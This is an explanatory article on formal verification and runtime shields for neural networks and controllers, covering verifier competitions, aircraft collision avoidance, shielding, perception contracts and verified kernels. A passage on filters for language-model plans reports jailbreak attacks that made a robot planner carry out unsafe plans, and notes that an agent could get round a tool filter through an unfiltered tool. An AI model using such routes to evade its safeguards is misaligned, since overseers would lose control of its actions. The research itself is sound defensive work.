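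With n ReLUs there are 2^n combinations, or about 2 × 10^90 for 300 ReLUs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case.

Reluplex, their verifier, delays splitting as long as it can. It starts with values that may break some of the ReLU relations and repairs them one at a time, splitting on a ReLU only after adjusting it five times. Each split also tightens the bounds on other ReLUs, and a ReLU whose input can no longer change sign doesn't need to be split. The researchers often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs settled all the others. Reluplex solved all eight simple test problems within a limit of four hours each. The optimisation program Gurobi solved three, and none of four general SMT solvers solved more than two.

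### What current verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares verifiers on networks and specifications that researchers submit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that eleven teams entered. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered the year before.

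The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the track's problems concern very small networks that classify sentences. α,β-CROWN settled all of those and 91 per cent of the rest. The table gives its results on some of the problem sets.

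| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, with weights of +1 or −1 | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier VGGNet-16 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

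The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for the largest network, but some let the opponent change only one pixel. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller but contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. The rates also depend on how the researchers chose the problems. Those who submitted the transformers had already removed the specifications that a simple method could prove.

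SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, looks for counterexamples and calculates linear bounds but never splits. It completed 544 proofs in the main track. On the collision-avoidance networks, it proved 54 of the 139 specifications that hold, so most of those specifications seem to need splitting or other refinements.

### An opponent who makes small changes to the input

Much of this work concerns opponents who can slightly alter a network's input. *Provable guarantees for data-driven policy synthesis* (Kwiatkowska, 2025) gives the usual definition of local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x if every input in a stated region around x receives the same label as x. The region often contains every input whose numbers each differ from the corresponding numbers in x by at most ε. An opponent who knows the network and x may choose any input in the region, and wins if the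 label changes.

*A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Wu, Wicker and colleagues, 2018) turns this choice into a game with many moves. In each round, the first player chooses a feature of the image, meaning a group of pixels, and the second player slightly changes pixels within it. The second player tries to make the network mislabel the image with as little total change as possible.

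If the first player helps the attacker, the value of the game is the maximum safe radius, which is the distance from the image to the nearest one with the wrong label. If the first player resists, the value measures how much protection comes from controlling which features the attacker may change. A real attacker usually chooses the pixels too, so a guarantee against one needs the version in which the first player helps.

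The method relies on a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change as the input changes. In the two-ReLU network, changing a or b by some amount changes y by at most that amount. If we test the nine combinations in which a and b are each 0, 0.5 or 1, the largest y we find is 1. In any other input, a and b are each within 0.25 of a tested value, so y is at most 1 + 0.25 + 0.25, which is 1.5. This proves the specification for every input, including the infinitely many we didn't test.

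A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and testing every combination of just three values for each would take 3^3072 tests. Wu and colleagues therefore search the game for upper and lower limits on the safe radius, which get closer together the longer the program runs. Any altered image that the network mislabels gives an upper limit. In one of their examples, changing an image by a straight-line distance of 0.88 turns the label "go right or straight" into "go left or straight", so the safe radius for that image can't be larger than 0.88.

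Fewer images can be certified when the opponent is allowed to make larger changes. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to be easy to prove robust. One labelled 83.5 per cent of a set of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0 per cent of the set against changes of up to 2 steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale for each colour value. A network of the same design labelled 57.2 per cent correctly, and 35.5 per cent could be certified against changes of up to 8 steps.

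Each of these proofs covers one image and a region of similar images around it, so a new photograph needs a new proof. A sticker on a sign usually falls outside the region, because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. Kwiatkowska argues that researchers should describe changes by their meaning rather than by pixels. One problem set in the competition partly does this by allowing the camera to move. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of its 100 specifications, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

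Robustness doesn't imply accuracy, since a classifier that gives every image the same label is robust everywhere. An opponent in a board game can also attack without altering the input. Attacks on Go programs use legal moves to reach positions far from any that a local proof would cover.

### Collision avoidance: the networks alone

Aircraft collision avoidance shows how much it matters which claim is verified. ACAS X is a family of systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder. ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, advises turns. Its designers calculated the best advice in advance and stored it in a table of more than two gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks, which together take up less than three megabytes, to imitate the table.

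Each network receives the distance to the intruder, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses which network to use based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten specifications, including these:

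| Situation | Required behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | Score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | Proved for 41 networks, out of time on 4 |
| Similar to the above | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, refuted for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead (two specifications) | Never advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks each |
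| Intruder near, approaching from the left | Advise a strong right turn | Proved for the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation | Never advise a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation, last advisory weak left | Advise "clear of conflict" or weak left | Refuted for the 1 network tested |

The researchers judged the 35 failures in the second row acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The counterexamples helped show that the specification was stricter than necessary.

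These checks took about ten days of computing, not counting the cases that ran out of time. In the 2026 competition, three verifiers settled all 186 combinations of network and specification, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. The specification holds in 139 combinations and fails in 47.

The proofs cover any position, heading and speed the intruder could have in the stated range, but only at a single moment. They don't cover what either aircraft does next. A network could alternate between advising a strong left turn one second and a strong right turn the next. Each turn might be reasonable on its own, but the aircraft would fly almost straight ahead.

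### Collision avoidance: the whole encounter

A proof that rules out collisions has to analyse the closed loop, meaning the networks, both aircraft and their movements over time. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed this loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*. They assumed, in the system's favour, that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory instantly, and the intruder flies in a straight line.

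Their method resembles the backward analysis of board games. They divided the possible situations into small cells, started from the cells where the aircraft collide, and worked backwards to find where encounters that end in a collision could begin. A path through the cells may exist only because the cells are too large, so they made the cells smaller until they found collisions that also happen with the original networks.

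The favourable assumptions make this result stronger. An intruder that can turn can also fly straight, so a collision with a straight-flying intruder also refutes any safety claim that allows for turns. If Bak and Tran had instead proved the networks safe, the proof would have covered only intruders that fly straight.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues studied the version of ACAS X that advises pilots to climb or descend. A hybrid system combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, which here are the advisories. They used a theorem prover to establish the positions from which an advisory is safe, assuming the pilot follows it and the intruding aircraft keeps a steady course.

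As a simplified example of such a theorem, suppose the aircraft must never be within both 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. They fly level at the same height and approach each other at 800 feet a second. The system advises one pilot to climb at 25 feet a second, and the pilot immediately accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second squared or more.

1. The aircraft reaches its climbing speed after at most 3.1 seconds and has then gained about 39 feet.
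2. It needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the remaining 61 feet, which makes about 5.6 seconds in total.
3. In that time the aircraft come 4,450 feet closer. The advisory is therefore safe if they are at least 4,950 feet apart when the system gives it.

This calculation covers every moment of the encounter and any stronger acceleration by the pilot. But if the intruder climbs the same way, the two aircraft stay at the same height and collide.

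Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice of the ACAS X version available at the time, and found cases where the two conflict. Their theorem's guarantee covers advice within the safe regions, so it doesn't cover all the advice that version gave.

In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) dropped the assumption of a steady course and treated the intruder as a second player that makes its own decisions within physical limits. They proved conditions under which the pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision. A separate proof must show that the system chooses that manoeuvre.

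In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) showed how to supply such a proof for a network. They use the safe region from a hybrid-system proof as the network's specification. If a network verifier proves that the network always stays within this region, the guarantee has no time limit. For networks that give vertical advice, they proved some scenarios safe and found counterexamples in others. The same kind of region can also serve as a shield, which corrects unsafe advice during flight, so no one has to prove beforehand that the network never gives any.

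The competition includes a related set of problems in which the network under test already contains the controller and the equations of motion. Each specification requires that a system starting in a given set of safe states always stays in that set. Three verifiers settled all twelve problems, proving six and refuting six. The systems have two to six state variables, so they are still far simpler than a complete aircraft.

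### Replacing the network with a decision tree

Another approach is to train a network and then replace it with something easier to verify. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces a method called VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a network. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about numbers such as the position of the ball. The tree plays the game, the network provides the move it would have made in each situation, and VIPER trains a new tree on these moves. It gives more weight to situations where a wrong move would do more harm.

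One of their examples is a simplified Pong, in which a paddle at the bottom of the screen has to keep a ball in play. Each path through the tree leads to one fixed action, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so Z3 can check all the possibilities. The researchers proved that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, at a speed within a stated range, it returns to the upper half within a fixed number of steps. The same argument applies after each return, so the player never misses.

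The first tree failed this check when Z3 found a starting position from which the paddle misses the ball. The researchers found that they could remove this counterexample either by adding a question at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in that situation, or by making the paddle slightly longer. Lengthening the paddle changes the game rather than improving the player, so the resulting guarantee holds only for the longer paddle.

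The simplified game has a wall in place of the other player, so the proof accounts only for differences in how the ball starts. The Atari version does have an opponent, but the proof for it establishes only local robustness, meaning that small changes in the measured positions don't change the tree's move. It doesn't guarantee that the tree wins. Neither proof applies to the original network, so the program has to play with the tree for the guarantees to hold.

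### When rounding breaks the proof

Many verifiers treat the network's calculations as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the last digit. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to its input and later subtracts it again. For an input of 1, a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic could prove that the output is 1, but the network running on a computer would output 0.

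Jia and Rinard turned this weakness into an attack in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021). They looked for images that a verifier could only just prove robust, then searched nearby for allowed variants that the running network mislabels. They also constructed networks for which another kind of verifier gives wrong results. Such inputs are probably very rare in ordinary use, but an opponent can search for them.

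Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic and that its safeguards don't guarantee soundness. Every 5,000 steps, Reluplex measures the accumulated error and restores its equations if the error exceeds one millionth.

A simple remedy is to prove more than the specification requires. The two-ReLU network has a proven limit of 1 and a required limit of 1.5, and rounding errors in such a short calculation are less than a millionth. This remedy doesn't help when the proof only just succeeds, as in Jia and Rinard's examples. A verifier can also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true value stays between them. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, according to its developers.

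The competition's organisers also had to deal with rounding. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke a specification's limits within a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a specification, another could refute it, and both could be marked correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network themselves with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample still gets its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against a verifier that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that borderline results may still differ on other software.

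Verifiers also contain ordinary programming mistakes. In the main track, NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and nnenum gave 58. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a set of problems designed to have hard-to-find counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had an AI system, Claude Code, write it in two months.

These counts can miss false proofs, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and normally discover a false proof only if another verifier finds a counterexample. An entry called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer problems, while no other verifier managed more than 123. Nobody found a counterexample to any of the 200, but the researchers who submitted the problems had already removed those with easily found counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers on other problems,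 so its transformer score is weak evidence that all 200 specifications hold.

A verifier can be right every time without proving anything. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's output from samples, and its developer says its positive results are unsound. It reported that 115 of the collision-avoidance specifications hold, and none of these answers was wrong. Ladner and colleagues name certificates for positive results as a long-term goal.

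## Adding a verified safety filter to an unverified player

A verifier often can't prove that a network behaves safely in every situation. The designer can then add a shield, a second, much simpler program that checks every action the player chooses and replaces any that could lead to a violation of the specification. For example, a shield can correct a collision-avoidance network's advice during flight. The proof covers only the shield, so the player can be a network of any size, a program that is still learning, or one whose code nobody has read.

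*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) showed how to compute a shield for players that learn by trial and error. The designer writes a specification and a simplified model of what the environment can do. A computer then finds the winning region of a game against that environment, and the shield allows only actions that stay inside the region.

### A pursuer on a line

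Suppose a player has work to do while a pursuer approaches. The distance between them is a whole number from 0 to 6, where 0 is a collision. Each turn the player either works, which leaves the distance unchanged, or retreats, which adds 1 up to the maximum of 6. The pursuer then reduces the distance by any whole number up to k. The specification is that the distance never reaches 0.

A program can find the winning region as follows:

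1. Start with every distance except 0.
2. Remove a distance if, whichever action the player takes there, the pursuer has a reply that leads out of the current set.
3. Repeat step 2 until a round removes nothing.

This is the retrograde analysis used for board games, except that a game that never ends counts as a success for the player.

With k = 1, the first round removes nothing. At distance 1, the player can retreat to 2, and the pursuer can only bring the distance back to 1. At distance 2 or more, the distance stays at least 1 even if the player works. The winning region is therefore distances 1 to 6. The shield always allows retreating but allows working only at distance 2 or more.

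With k = 2, the same procedure removes everything:

| Round | Removed | Distances left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 to 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 to 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 to 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 to 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 and 6 |
| 5 | 5 and 6 | none |

The first round marks distance 1 as unsafe, because the pursuer can still reach a player who retreats to 2. Distance 2 is unsafe in the next round, since the pursuer can follow a retreat to 3 by reducing the distance to 1. In the last round, a player at 5 or 6 can be at 6 after retreating, but the pursuer reduces this to 4, which is already unsafe. The round in which a distance becomes unsafe equals the number of turns the pursuer needs to force a collision from there. For example, a player who starts at 6 and always retreats is at 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 after successive turns.

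Giving the opponent one extra unit of speed has removed the whole guarantee, and more room wouldn't restore it. If the maximum distance were 1,000, the pursuer would need 999 turns but could still force a collision. The result depends on whether the player can retreat as fast as the pursuer approaches. If a retreat added 2, all six distances would be safe again, and the shield would allow work from 3 upward. A designer should therefore repeat the calculation with slightly stronger opponents before relying on a shield, because the first result doesn't show how close the guarantee is to failing.

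### Why the player doesn't matter

A shield allows only actions that keep the play in the winning region whatever the environment does. Every state in the region has at least one such action, so the shield always has an action to allow. "The state is in the winning region" is therefore an invariant, and because the region contains no unsafe states, the play never reaches one. This holds however the player chooses among the allowed actions, even if it picks the worst one every time.

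Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A preemptive shield gives the player a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the player choose and replaces any unsafe choice with a safe one, so it also works with an already trained player that wasn't designed for a shield. Either way, the shield has to stay on after training, since the player may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

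One example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, users draw off between 0 and 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres could add 6 litres before it can close again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93. The game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

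Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks an action only if the action could lead to a violation of the specification in some environment that fits the model. More environments fit a cruder model, so the shield blocks more actions. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the limited use of shielding so far to the expertise and engineering effort that such models require.

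### Building a program from its specification

Shielding borrows its calculation from reactive synthesis, in which a computer builds the whole program from a specification. Designers usually write the specification in linear temporal logic, which adds statements about time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on", F means "at some step from now on", and X means "at the next step". Part of the specification for the water tank is:

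```
G(level > 0)  and  G(level < 100)
G( (open and X closed)  →  (XX closed and XXX closed) )
```

The second line requires a valve that has just closed to stay closed for two more steps. The synthesis program turns the formula into a small machine that tracks the relevant history, such as how long the valve has been closed. It combines this machine with the model of the environment to form a game, then searches for a winning strategy, which would be a correct program. If there is none, no program can meet the specification in that model, and the designer learns this before writing any code. Synthesis has to choose one action, whereas a shield allows every safe action and lets the player choose among them.

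Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, points out that synthesis has to exhaustively explore an explicit, finite model, which makes it impractical for the open-ended tasks where learning does best.

As with any opponent model, a narrower assumption about the environment can make an impossible guarantee possible. Suppose the designer learns that the pursuer with k = 2 must stand still for a turn after closing by 2. The specification becomes:

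```
G(double step → X rest)  →  G(distance > 0)
```

The state of the game must now include whether the pursuer has to rest. Distances from 2 to 6 are always safe, and distance 1 is safe only when the pursuer has to rest. One fact about the opponent has restored almost the whole winning region, but the guarantee now holds only if that fact is true.

### When the environment breaks an assumption

In logic, an if-then statement is true, or "holds vacuously", whenever its "if" part is false. If the pursuer makes two double steps in a row, the assumption is false, so the specification is met whatever happens next, including a collision. The synthesised program may then retreat, work or shut down, because all of these are equally correct.

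Alshiekh and colleagues' shields have the same gap. When the environment does something the model excludes, the game enters what they call a "paradise state", where the player has already won. If the tank springs a leak and loses 3 litres in one second, for example, the shield moves to the paradise state and allows every action from then on. This definition is reasonable, since no shield can account for an environment outside its model. But it means the filter stops blocking actions just when something has gone wrong, so the designer has to add a fallback.

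A program may even make an assumption false itself. For example, if the specification assumes that the player's camera always has the pursuer in view, a program can meet the specification by turning the camera away. Assumptions should therefore concern only things the player can't influence.

A robust specification also requires something of the program after a limited violation. Suppose the pursuer normally closes by at most 1 but may make up to r double steps during the whole game, with no rest afterwards. The same calculation gives:

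| Double steps still possible (r) | Safe distances | Shield allows work from | Turns of work, starting at 6, if the pursuer always closes by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 6 | 2 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 to 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 to 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 to 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 and 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | none | never | none |

The sets of safe distances are the same ones that the calculation for k = 2 produced round by round. Each violation the guarantee has to tolerate now removes one distance from it, whereas previously a single violation voided it. The last column shows how much work is lost in exchange.

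A program can also check its assumptions while it runs, by comparing each observed step with the model. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) distinguishes runtime verification, which reports violations, from runtime enforcement, which prevents them. The player can enforce rules on its own actions but can only report what the pursuer does. The report comes after the double step, so it helps only if the player started far enough away. At distance 1, a player who retreats has already collided by the time of the report. At distance 3, a player who keeps retreating has two more turns before the turn in which the pursuer can reach it, and could use them to call for help.

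If no reliable model exists, a program can estimate one. The method in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the probability of each outcome of an action and by default recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes, or runs of the task. The shield uses deliberately pessimistic estimates, but these can still be wrong, and the experiments count how many episodes were unsafe. Delgrange goes further and proposes a verifier that continually measures how far the learned model has drifted from reality and rejects risky decisions when the margin becomes too small. This is a research agenda, and nobody has yet shown that it works at scale.

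### A safe player may do nothing useful

Against a pursuer with k = 1, which closes by 1 every turn, a player that always retreats never collides but does no work. Even the best player can work for only five turns, because each turn of work reduces the distance by one unit and retreating only keeps it the same. So "never collide" is achievable from every distance, but "keep returning to work" is impossible.

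A filter can prevent a violation of "never collide" because the violation happens at a definite step, and the filter can block the action that leads to it. A player that never works doesn't violate "eventually work" at any particular step, because it could always start on the next one. Blocking single actions therefore can't enforce this requirement unless the designer adds a deadline.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments, a shield's effect on performance varied. In a grid world with a moving opponent, the shielded players never crashed, but the only version to find the best route let the player rank three actions at a time and didn't penalise it for unsafe suggestions. In the Atari submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about surfacing and left the player's performance unchanged. In the water tank, players with and without a shield found the best policy,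 but the shielded ones found it sooner.

### When the sensors are wrong

The shield for the pursuer requires an exact distance reading. If the sensor can be wrong by 1 in either direction, a reading of 2 may mean a true distance of 1, where working could cause a collision. The remedy is for the shield to use the smallest distance consistent with the reading, which with k = 1 means allowing work only at readings of 3 or more.

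Sayan Mitra and colleagues at the University of Illinois developed a general form of this argument, called a perception contract. The contract gives, for each true state, a set of readings that the sensor may produce. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- Conformance: in all the conditions covered, the actual reading is in the set.
- Correctness: the closed loop meets its specification whenever the readings come from the set.

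For the pursuer, the contract is that the sensor's reading is within 1 of the true distance. Correctness can be calculated from the game, but conformance depends on the sensor. If the sensor is a camera and a large neural network, researchers usually can't prove conformance and have to estimate it from samples.

*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. The algorithm learned an error band from about 40,000 samples, then checked whether any errors within the band could take the aircraft out of its approach corridor. If so, it divided up the starting positions, narrowed the range of lighting conditions and tried again. After 12 rounds it had found a set of conditions under which it could prove that no errors within the band would take the aircraft out of the corridor. This set excluded a patch of nearly normal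 lighting, where glare from the sun made the runway too bright for the network to find its reference points.

All 30 simulated landings within the proven conditions stayed in the corridor, while 8 of the 10 outside them left it. But the proof requires the error band to contain every reading, and it contained only 92.4 per cent of those sampled. The 30 landings suggest the aircraft can tolerate some readings outside the band, but they are also consistent with a failure rate of nearly 10 per cent. Random samples also don't cover an opponent who shines a light into the camera.

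Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract while the car is driving. The true state is unknown then, so they reverse the contract. A second network estimates which true states could have produced the reading, and the controller acts on the riskiest of these. They prove that this keeps the car safe if conformance holds and a riskier state never needs a gentler response.

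The tests covered 54 simulated driving scenarios, combining three tracks, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect sensing, all 54 were safe. With real vision networks, 45 ended in a collision or with the car leaving its lane. The correction made 33 of the 45 safe, and the car took only 2.8 per cent longer on average. In the other 12, more than a fifth of all the scenarios, the true state was at some point outside the estimated set. This violated the theorem's main condition, so the theorem didn't apply. A monitor can't easily detect such failures, because it would need the true state, for example from an independent sensor.

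A shield can also work with predictions that have a known error rate. Kwiatkowska describes a robot that builds its shield as it moves through a crowd, using statistical bounds on where pedestrians will walk next. The shield's guarantee holds with a probability the designer chooses in advance.

### Filters for plans written by language models

A language model can control a robot or a set of software tools by writing a plan. The rules the model should follow are usually in ordinary language too, so a filter has to translate them before it can check the plan.

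In *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (2025), Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues built a filter called RoboGuard and tested it in simulation and on a real robot, with a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. A separate language model, which never sees the user's messages, reads the designer's safety rules and the robot's current map. It then writes temporal-logic constraints, which could include never entering a particular area. A conventional program checks the plan against these constraints. If the plan breaks any of them, the program replaces it with a plan that satisfies them all.

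Ravichandran and colleagues attacked the planner with jailbreaks, messages designed to get around a model's safety training. The robot carried out 92.3 per cent of the unsafe plans without the filter and less than 2.5 per cent with it. They proved that the checking program always returns a plan that satisfies the constraints, whatever the planner proposes. The remaining failures therefore probably came from wrong constraints or a wrong map, which the theorem doesn't cover. They acknowledge that safety depends on the constraints matching what the designer meant.

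Some constraints also require the filter to judge what has just happened, such as whether the robot has a firm grip on an object. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of thirteen systems that judge from images whether a robot's manipulation succeeded. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5.

MENTOR (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) is a filter for language models that use software tools. Language models translate a written manual, such as a company's rules for booking travel, into temporal logic and into limits on what each tool call may contain. An algorithm then solves a game in which the agent chooses the calls and the environment chooses the results. In the paper's example, the agent must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for trips under 500 kilometres, and may book business class only for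 an urgent trip with no economy seats left.

A filter that only blocks calls would stop a premature booking, but the agent might keep retrying it. MENTOR also suggests a call that would make progress, here the distance check, and prevents the agent from finishing while the booking is outstanding. This partly makes up for a shield's inability to enforce performance, although an agent can still ignore the suggestion. On three benchmarks covering eight domains, small open-weight models with the filter followed the manuals better than proprietary models without it.

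To check the translation, one language model writes the formal rules while another writes example cases and labels them as compliant or not. Both revise until the rules and labels agree or they reach the attempt limit. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is some evidence that the translation is correct, but not proof. A language model also interprets the task and the tools' replies while the agent is working. The trusted base therefore includes several language models, even though the game between them is solved exactly.

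Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems, such as a hotel booking without a flight. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a system that checks the whole plan against temporal-logic rules before the first action. The filter in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) tries each call on a copy of its world model and makes the call only if the result is acceptable. The filter's guarantee covers only actions that pass through it. If an agent can't book a flight directly but can email a travel agent through an unfiltered tool, the proof about booking calls is still valid, but it doesn't prevent the booking. The boundary checklist must therefore include every tool the agent can reach.

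## Carrying the proof over to a running program under attack

A proof about a strategy or a shield concerns a mathematical object, but an opponent plays against a program running on a computer. Suppose the Nim program shares a machine with another program that handles network messages. Bouton's theorem gives the right move in every position, but the running program makes that move only if everything in this table also works.

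| Link | What has to hold | Example of a failure | How to depend on it less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The formal rules match the game people are playing | The formal rules have the wrong player winning | Review by people, tests on known cases |
| Source code | The code chooses the specified moves | A loop skips the last heap | A program verifier |
| Compiler | The machine code does what the source code does | An optimisation removes the input check | A verified compiler, or a proof about the machine code |
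| Operating system | Other programs can't change the game's memory | A hijacked network program turns a heap of 1 into a heap of 3 | A verified kernel |
| Hardware | The processor and memory behave as documented | A bit flips in memory | Error-correcting memory, testing |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false theorem through | A small checker, and a second one written separately |

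Accidents rarely cause most of these failures, but an opponent can pick one and work on it.

### seL4: a kernel proved down to its machine code

The kernel is the part of an operating system that controls memory and what each program may do. seL4 is a very small kernel that leaves everything it can to ordinary programs. If seL4 works correctly, a hijacked network program can't alter the Nim heaps unless the designer gave it access to them.

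Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's C code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel. They assumed that the compiler, the hardware and the kernel's assembly code were correct. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the kernel's size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The proof covered 7,500 lines of the C and took 200,000 lines of handwritten Isabelle. Design, documentation, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years, or one for every 300 verified lines, but this includes new research and tools that later projects could reuse.

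The group has since extended the proof to the compiled kernel. On supported processors, an automatic tool proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* no longer lists the compiler among the things users must trust on those processors. The group also proved that the abstract specification implies security properties. For example, programs can't change data without permission or read it through the kernel's stored data.

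The 2009 proof left out the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, so it assumes they are correct. It also assumes that the processor behaves as the model describes and that devices such as network cards don't write to memory that the kernel hasn't assigned to them. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists further work on a version for several processor cores, a new scheduler, and a model of the hardware that translates memory addresses.

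The assumption about hardware is weaker against an opponent than against random faults. Kim, Daly and colleagues showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (2014) that a program can read memory so rapidly that it flips bits in neighbouring memory it isn't allowed to write. A random fault is unlikely to hit the one number that matters, but an attacker can keep trying to hit it.

The designer also decides which program gets access to what. If the network program has permission to write to the memory that holds the heaps, seL4 will correctly let it do so.

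### Opponents who measure time

seL4's confidentiality proof covers information that passes through data the kernel stores, but excludes information that leaks through timing, which Trustworthy Systems says users must deal with empirically.

Suppose a poker program needs two seconds to choose a move with a strong hand and one second with a weak hand. An opponent who times the moves learns something about the hidden cards without reading any memory. The program's calculated exploitability no longer applies, because it holds only for an opponent who sees just the bets and the open cards. The program can prevent this by sending every move exactly three seconds after its turn begins.

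Leaks between two programs on the same processor are harder to close. Both use the same cache, a small, fast memory for recent data, so each can slow the other down and measure the effect. The seL4 researchers have tested ways to prevent this and are working on proofs for them.

### Where the bugs were in verified systems

If a proof works as intended, any remaining bugs should lie outside the part it covers. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems in which several computers work together on shared data. Some of the bugs crashed servers or produced wrong results.

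*Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Faria, 2017) reports that none of the 16 bugs was in the verified protocols, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking there. The bugs were in the specifications, in auxiliary tools, and above all in the "shim", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that a specification can guarantee too little, for example by leaving open whether the system may carry out the same request twice.

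A repeated message could defeat the Nim program in the same way:

1. The heaps are 1, 4 and 5. The opponent takes one object from the heap of 5, leaving 1, 4 and 4.
2. The program correctly takes the heap of 1, leaving two heaps of 4.
3. The shim delivers the opponent's message a second time. The program treats it as a new move and now believes that the heaps are 4 and 3.
4. The program correctly answers this position by taking one object from the heap of 4. But it is really the opponent's turn, so the message is invalid and the program loses the game.

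The verified code chose the right reply to every message it received, but repeated messages still caused a problem. Numbering the messages and ignoring repeats would fix this, but the shim's numbering would then have to be either proved correct or thoroughly tested. Fonseca and colleagues built a testing toolkit for such interfaces that could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

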